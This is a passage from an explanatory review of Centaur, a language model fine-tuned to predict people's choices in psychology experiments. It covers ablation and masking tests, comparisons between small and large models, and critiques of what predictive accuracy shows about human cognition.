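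Post-training could plausibly even make predictions worse, because it rewards good answers and a person's next choice is often not a good answer. On the worked trial, a model that leans towards the better ship would be wrong about a habitual player more often than one that continues the record. The base model is therefore an important comparison in studies that use language models to predict people, and a chat model's poor result shouldn't count against language models in general.

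This is consistent with CogBench, where models with RLHF behaved slightly more like people on average. CogBench examined the choices models made as players, while this comparison tests how well they predict what particular people did. A model might make sensible choices like an average person's and still be bad at predicting the choices of someone who plays differently.

Binz and colleagues used the same method to train a smaller model, Minitaur, from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. Minitaur did well on experiments close to its training data but was less reliable on unfamiliar ones. It needs much less compute to run, so it is convenient for trying out a study before using Centaur.

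The planned successor to Psych-101 is Psych-201. *Centaur* invites other researchers to contribute data to it through an open repository. The new dataset is meant to add areas such as social psychology and the psychology of language, and to reduce the bias towards people from Western, educated and rich countries. It is also meant to include each person's age, personality traits and social background in the text.

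Adding ages to the prompt would be particularly useful for the two-step task, because people's planning varies with age. A researcher could then give the same network the same task, change only the stated age, and see whether the model-based weight of its simulated sessions rises from childhood to adulthood. Any rise would reflect what the network had learned about children and adults, since its own capacity to plan would be the same throughout.

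## Checking what a choice-predicting model uses

Centaur predicts two-step choices better than the hybrid learning model does. Its predictions may depend on the ships, planets and treasure in the record, but some of its accuracy could come from a person's tendency to press certain keys. Researchers can test this by removing or changing parts of the record and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

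A predictor can reach a low error from a player's key habits alone, so a low error doesn't show that it has used anything about the task. For example, an invented player stays with the same ship on 75% of rounds. A predictor that knows only this, and never reads where the ship went or what was there, has an average error of 0.56 on the choice of ship. The hybrid model's average error in Binz and colleagues' comparison was 0.60.

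### Removing the instructions, or everything except the choices

In 2025, Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu tested Centaur on four experiments after cutting most of the text, and Liu and Ding ran similar tests on another set of four. Both teams found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, by Nick Oh and Fernand Gobet, describes both studies.

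In one of Xie and Zhu's experiments, people looked at several cues and gave a judgement from one to nine. Removing the cues left only a list of numbers. In another, people chose among many options with related pay-offs, and Xie and Zhu deleted the aim of the task and all the pay-offs. Oh and Gobet later gave Centaur similarly reduced records of both tasks. Centaur kept about a quarter of its lead over guessing in the judgement task and about half in the other. Past choices evidently help predict later ones, since people repeat themselves.

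Liu and Ding removed the instructions, replaced them with instructions that contradicted the task, or left only the choices. In one of their tasks, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. In Oh and Gobet's version of the test, Centaur's error on this task was 0.49 with or without the instructions. With only the choices and a line listing the possible keys, it was 0.69, the same as guessing. So Centaur's predictions on this task depended on information about the trees and the points, but not on the instructions.

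Ignoring the instructions isn't necessarily a fault in a model that predicts choices. After fifty rounds, the record shows which ships exist, where they have flown and what was on each planet. If new instructions contradict what a person has been doing all that time, the best prediction may well be that the person will carry on as before. An assistant model should follow the new instructions, but Centaur is meant to predict what people will choose.

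### Hiding what people saw

Oh and Gobet wanted to separate the content of a record from its layout. They used Centaur's method to train fourteen models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101, and used eight of them for this test. One condition keeps every line of the record but replaces the specifics with vague phrases. In the two-step task, for example, the line after a choice becomes "You end up on a planet. You find an outcome."

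They measured how much of a model's lead over guessing was left:

retention = (guessing error − error with the changed record) / (guessing error − error with the full record)

A retention of 1 means that the model lost nothing, and 0 means that it did no better than guessing.

| Record | What the model can read | Average retention |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Instructions, options, choices and results | 1.00 |
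| No instructions | Options, choices and results | 0.84 |
| Content masked | Choices and vague phrases | −0.12 |
| History only | Choices and a list of possible keys | −0.26 |

All eight models got worse at each step. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither past choices nor the layout of the text is enough to explain the models' accuracy.

The test covered 32 experiments, but the averages include only 27. In the other five, people typed numbers or gave several kinds of answer in the same session, so there is no single error for guessing and retention can't be calculated.

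The abstract also states that masking the content destroys 75.7% of learned information, but that figure is the content's share of the total fall in retention. Average retention falls by 1.26 from the full record to the history-only one, and about 0.96 of that 1.26 is lost when the content is masked. Masking the content therefore destroys about 96% of what the models had learned.

Even that figure depends heavily on a few experiments. Oh and Gobet also publish Centaur's own errors with each kind of record, which let us calculate its retention in each of the 27 experiments. With the content masked, the average is about −0.2, close to that of the smaller models. But five experiments have values between −1.5 and −7, and without them the average is about 0.5. The median is also about 0.5, or about 0.25 with the history alone. In a typical experiment, then, Centaur loses about half of its lead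 when the content is masked. That is good evidence that it uses the content, but it may also rely on patterns in past choices more than the average suggests.

### Why the two-step errors are worse than guessing

Three of those five experiments are the two-step datasets in Psych-101. These are Centaur's errors:

| Dataset | Full record | No instructions | Content masked | History only | Guessing |
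|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kool and colleagues, 2016 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 0.69 |
| Kool and colleagues, 2017 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 0.69 |
| Zorowitz and Niv, 2023 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.69 |

The errors with masked content look very high, but masking also removes the names of the available ships, which a fair test would leave in. In Kool and colleagues' newer version of the task, a round offers either ships D and M or ships V and X. The full record names the pair on offer, so a guesser has a 50% chance of being right and an error of 0.69. The masked record mentions only "spaceships", after an opening line that lists all four keys, so a guesser has a 25% chance and an error of 1.39. Oh and Gobet still compare the result with 0.69, so a model can appear to do worse than guessing just because its input doesn't show which ships the person could choose.

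A predictor that had to guess which pair was on offer, but predicted a person's choices within each pair as well as Centaur does with the full record, would have an error of 0.48 + 0.69 = 1.17, close to Centaur's 1.18.

This match may be a coincidence, because the dataset seems to mix two versions of the task. Kool and colleagues' sessions had only 125 rounds, but the 367 people in the dataset made about 183 choices each. Some of them must therefore have chosen aliens as well as ships, and masking hides less for those people.

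In Zorowitz and Niv's dataset, everyone has the same two ships in every round, and masking hides which planet the person has reached and therefore which two aliens are available. If the ships follow the usual 70/30 odds, hiding the planet accounts for at least 0.31 of the 0.46 rise in average error. That leaves at most 0.15 for everything else, including hiding whether the person found treasure or junk. Centaur's lead over guessing was 0.18 before masking, so we can't tell from the two-step results whether hiding the treasure removed most of that lead or very little of it.

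### A mask for the two-step task

A better test would always leave the available options in the record. It could then hide the planets and the treasure separately and measure the error on the choice of ship:

| What is hidden | Predictor that uses only past keys | Predictor that also uses treasure | Predictor that uses treasure and planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets | no change | no change | error rises |
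| Treasure | no change | error rises | error rises |

In the two-step task, a person chooses a spaceship, which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another, and may find treasure there. Hiding the planets from the record tests whether a model uses them to predict the person's next choice. Its prediction error should rise only if it takes into account where the treasure was, and not just which ship was chosen and whether treasure followed. The rise should be largest after a ship has flown to its less usual planet, and in the records of people who plan.

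In two of Oh and Gobet's experiments, the models predicted better with the trials removed completely than with their content masked by vague phrases (a retention of 0.42 against 0.20 in one, and 0.57 against 0.37 in the other). The researchers suggest that a model may treat a phrase like "some points" as a real result. Shuffling the planet names between rounds would avoid this, because every line would still look normal. If only the planet names are shuffled, the experimenter could shuffle them separately within rounds that brought treasure and rounds that didn't. This would keep each planet's overall success rate the same and change only its connection with the ships and the timing of the treasure.

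Oh and Gobet instead used shuffling to test whether models like Centaur treat trials as a sequence even where their order carries no information, as critics including Namazova and colleagues had suggested. They put earlier trials in 50 random orders and checked whether the predictions changed. The fine-tuned models' predictions hardly changed in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and each trial is independent, but they changed in a task about money now or later, where each offer depends on the person's last answer.

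Both results are desirable, but each alone has a simple alternative explanation. A model could be unaffected by the order of earlier trials because it ignores them, or sensitive to the order because it copies the latest key. Together, the results make it unlikely that the models follow either rule everywhere.

### Small models

If a much smaller network predicts people as well as Centaur, Centaur's accuracy can't depend on abilities that only a large network has. On Psych-101, small networks came very close. The table gives the errors of some of Oh and Gobet's models on new people in the two-step datasets, before and after training on Psych-101:

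| Model | Kool and colleagues, 2016 | Kool and colleagues, 2017 | Zorowitz and Niv, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.67 → 0.54 | 0.62 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.63 → 0.48 | 0.63 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.51 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.67 → 0.52 | 0.67 → 0.55 | 0.64 → 0.52 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.61 → 0.49 | 0.61 → 0.53 | 0.58 → 0.51 |
| Centaur, 70 billion (after training) | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

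Before training, the smallest Qwen network was no better than guessing on the 2016 data. After training, its error was only 0.03 higher than that of a network more than a hundred times its size. An even smaller network, with 135 million parameters, reached only about 0.60 on all three datasets, although it could also process less of each session at once.

Across tasks, training reduced the average error of the eight main models by 0.188, while the largest Qwen model's error was only 0.019 lower than the smallest's. With adapters of width 4, it took a network of 8 billion parameters to match Centaur, but with a width of 32 or more, 0.6 billion were enough.

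New experiments favoured larger models. Oh and Gobet tested the models on 18 experiments from Psych-201. For the 15 with a clear guessing level, they calculated how far each model got from guessing towards perfect prediction:

| Model | Psych-101, new people | Psych-201, new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen3 14B, trained | 48% | 45% |
| Qwen3 14B, not trained on Psych-101 | 34% | 37% |
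| Centaur | 46% | 46% |

On the new experiments, the small trained model did worse than a large model that had not been trained on Psych-101. The smallest models fell behind, but the 14-billion-parameter model nearly matched Centaur, so a model smaller than Centaur can transfer.

Model size mattered less in the two new experiments that used two-step tasks. On data from Shahar and colleagues, the trained 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model had an error of 0.48, compared with 0.46 for Centaur and 0.69 for guessing. This may be because Psych-101 contains similar tasks.

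On the other dataset, from Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues, the small Qwen model had an error of 0.26 both before and after training, compared with 0.46 for Centaur and 1.39 for guessing among the four keys. Since the small model did this well without any training on people's choices, much of the dataset must be easy to predict from the text, perhaps because only one key is valid at some steps. The average error is weak evidence about planning unless researchers remove these forced responses.

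Learning to predict people in planning tasks also didn't make the models better planners. Oh and Gobet gave the eight models a separate set of formal planning problems before and after training. Average scores fell for all eight, by 2 to 15 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for six. This isn't surprising, since the training rewarded them for matching people, not for choosing well.

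### General models with a list of the outcomes

Da Pelo and colleagues asked whether models not trained on Psych-101 could predict two-step choices as well as Centaur. They gave five general language models a description of the task and a file of trial information. For each round, a retrieval program looked up the relevant part of the file and added it to the prompt.

The test used 300 human choices, two from each of 150 rounds. Most providers of these models don't reveal the probability of each answer, so the researchers asked each model for every choice 150 times and counted how often it gave the person's answer. They recorded 120 matches, for example, as a probability of 80%. They then compared the errors with Centaur's published error of 0.51 on the magic-carpet version, using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two sets of scores vary equally.

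| Model | Average error | Difference from Centaur | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | +0.028 | 0.095 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | +0.037 | 0.046 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | +0.038 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | +0.042 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 | +0.058 | 0.002 |

All five had lower errors than those published for the hybrid model (0.61) and for Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning (0.63). The difference between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick has a P of 0.095, which corresponds to a 95% interval from roughly −0.01 to +0.06. Maverick could therefore be as accurate as Centaur or clearly worse, although Da Pelo and colleagues describe the difference as negligible.

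A bigger problem is that the file listed, for each round, where each ship would fly and which aliens would give treasure, and the instructions told the models to base their choices on this list. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current round's rewards from the file, the error rose to 0.669 for Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to the 0.693 that guessing gives. The models' success therefore depended almost entirely on information the human players lacked when they chose.

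It is also unclear why this information helped so much. People can't see which alien is about to give treasure, so their choices should match the list only a little more often than chance. If they matched it 60% of the time, a predictor that used only the list would have an error of at least 0.67. For that predictor to reach an error of 0.54, people's choices would have to match the list about 77% of the time.

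The way the researchers estimated probabilities adds to the uncertainty. They set the temperature to 0, so any variation between the 150 answers probably comes from small differences in how the provider runs the model and may not reflect the probability the model assigns to each choice. Da Pelo and colleagues warn against treating the comparison with Centaur as direct.

So the experiment doesn't establish that general models can match Centaur on this task from a description of the task alone. Oh and Gobet's small models are better evidence that Centaur's accuracy isn't unique, because they received the same kind of record as Centaur and the researchers scored them the same way.

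### What an equal fit leaves open

Da Pelo and colleagues argue that a good fit can't show that a model chooses as people do, because systems that work in quite different ways can make the same predictions. They call the mistaken inference the "ascription fallacy". Their argument doesn't depend on the results of their experiment.

Two models can have the same average error and still make different predictions. Suppose one model has an error of 0.50 after every kind of transition, while another has 0.40 after common transitions and 0.73 after rare ones. If 70% of transitions are common, both average about 0.50, but the second model is worse than guessing on the trials that distinguish planning from model-free learning. Comparing errors by type of trial would reveal this. If two models agreed on every type of trial and also responded in the same way to changes in the record, there would be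 more reason to suspect that they use a similar method, but this still wouldn't be certain.

Da Pelo and colleagues also score Centaur on how closely its workings match those that theories of the two-step task attribute to people. They look for four features: learning from each result as it arrives, an explicit calculation that combines routes with the value of each planet, a memory that lasts from the first choice to the outcome, and a human-like limit on that memory. They credit Centaur only with the lasting memory. Combined with its scores for generality and for matching human performance, this gives Centaur an overall "cognitive plausibility" of 0.42 out of 1.

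Da Pelo and colleagues' score for Centaur depends on a judgement that they didn't test. They decide that Centaur doesn't calculate a planned value, because a network of its type has no explicit table of transitions. But a network could carry the same information in its internal activity, and Qin and colleagues found that other language models do store links between facts and combine them. If Centaur received credit for calculating a planned value, its overall score would rise to about 0.59. Da Pelo and colleagues did test their weights, and changing these by 30% moved the score between 0.32 and 0.51, but they didn't vary the yes-or-no judgements, which matter more.

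Da Pelo and colleagues have a better case on brain activity. They showed some of the same general models an example, then asked them to produce activity levels for 14 brain regions at each choice. The outputs correlated at up to 0.93 with the activity in people's brains. This figure isn't comparable with Centaur's peak of about 0.37, because Centaur's analysis followed each region over a session, whereas this one compared the 14 regions with each other at each choice. Some regions are usually more active than others, so a model could do well just by repeating the example every time. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that a high correlation of this kind is weak evidence of human-like processing.

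### Prediction and explanation

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that even predicting people's choices perfectly would not explain them, because a theory of cognition has to specify mechanisms, such as how people store memories or learn from reward. Centaur specifies none, so they regard it as a step towards a general model of behaviour and away from a theory of cognition.

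Orr and colleagues' most useful argument is that a theory should rule something out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or longer lists to be easier to remember than shorter ones. The researchers expect that Centaur could learn either pattern if it appeared in the training data.

In the two-step task, Feher da Silva and Hare found negative effects of reward that the hybrid model couldn't explain, which led them to discover that participants had misunderstood the instructions. A network trained on the same data would have learned these effects, and its low error would have given the researchers no reason to check the instructions.

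Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur has 70 billion parameters but learned from only about ten million choices, or roughly 7,000 parameters per choice. This overstates the problem, since training changed only about 100 million parameters, or about nine per choice, and the tests used people who were not in the training data. Orr and colleagues also object that people saw pictures and often had little time to choose, whereas Centaur reads text. This objection is harder to answer because Binz and colleagues didn't give people the text version, so no one can tell how much the change of format would have affected their choices.

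Orr and colleagues go too far, however, when they argue that without explicit mechanisms there is no path from Centaur to a theory. A network can contain mechanisms that its makers didn't write down, and researchers can look for them by editing its internal activity and watching how its predictions change. This work might fail, or might find a mechanism unlike anything in people, but the lack of explicit mechanisms doesn't establish either outcome in advance.

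Oh and Gobet largely accept the distinction between prediction and explanation, and defend a more modest use of predictive models. Researchers can use an accurate predictor to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all (the "noise ceiling"), and so how much a theory still has to explain. Oh and Gobet cite a study by Kuperwajs and colleagues of the board game 4-in-a-row. Networks trained on 82.8 million moves predicted players' moves better than an existing theory of how people search for good moves. By comparing the two, the researchers found failures of the theory that they couldn't have seen in the raw data.

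Once the hybrid model has separate parameters for each person, a researcher could do the same with the two-step task by finding the choices that Centaur predicts better than the hybrid model by the widest margin. The hybrid model may have the wrong account of planning if these are ship choices after rare transitions, but planning isn't the problem if they are choices between aliens.

Centaur's error sets only a provisional ceiling on how well choices can be predicted, since a better model might find patterns that Centaur misses. Most of Oh and Gobet's larger models end up with nearly the same error, and each doubling of the training data helps less than the one before, which suggests that they are close to a limit. But all of them learned from the same records by the same method, so the limit may come from the method rather than from how predictable people are. Oh and Gobet recommend such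 estimates only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101. In the two-step task, part of what a network can predict may be a habit of alternating keys or returning to the same side of the screen, which a theory of planning doesn't have to explain.
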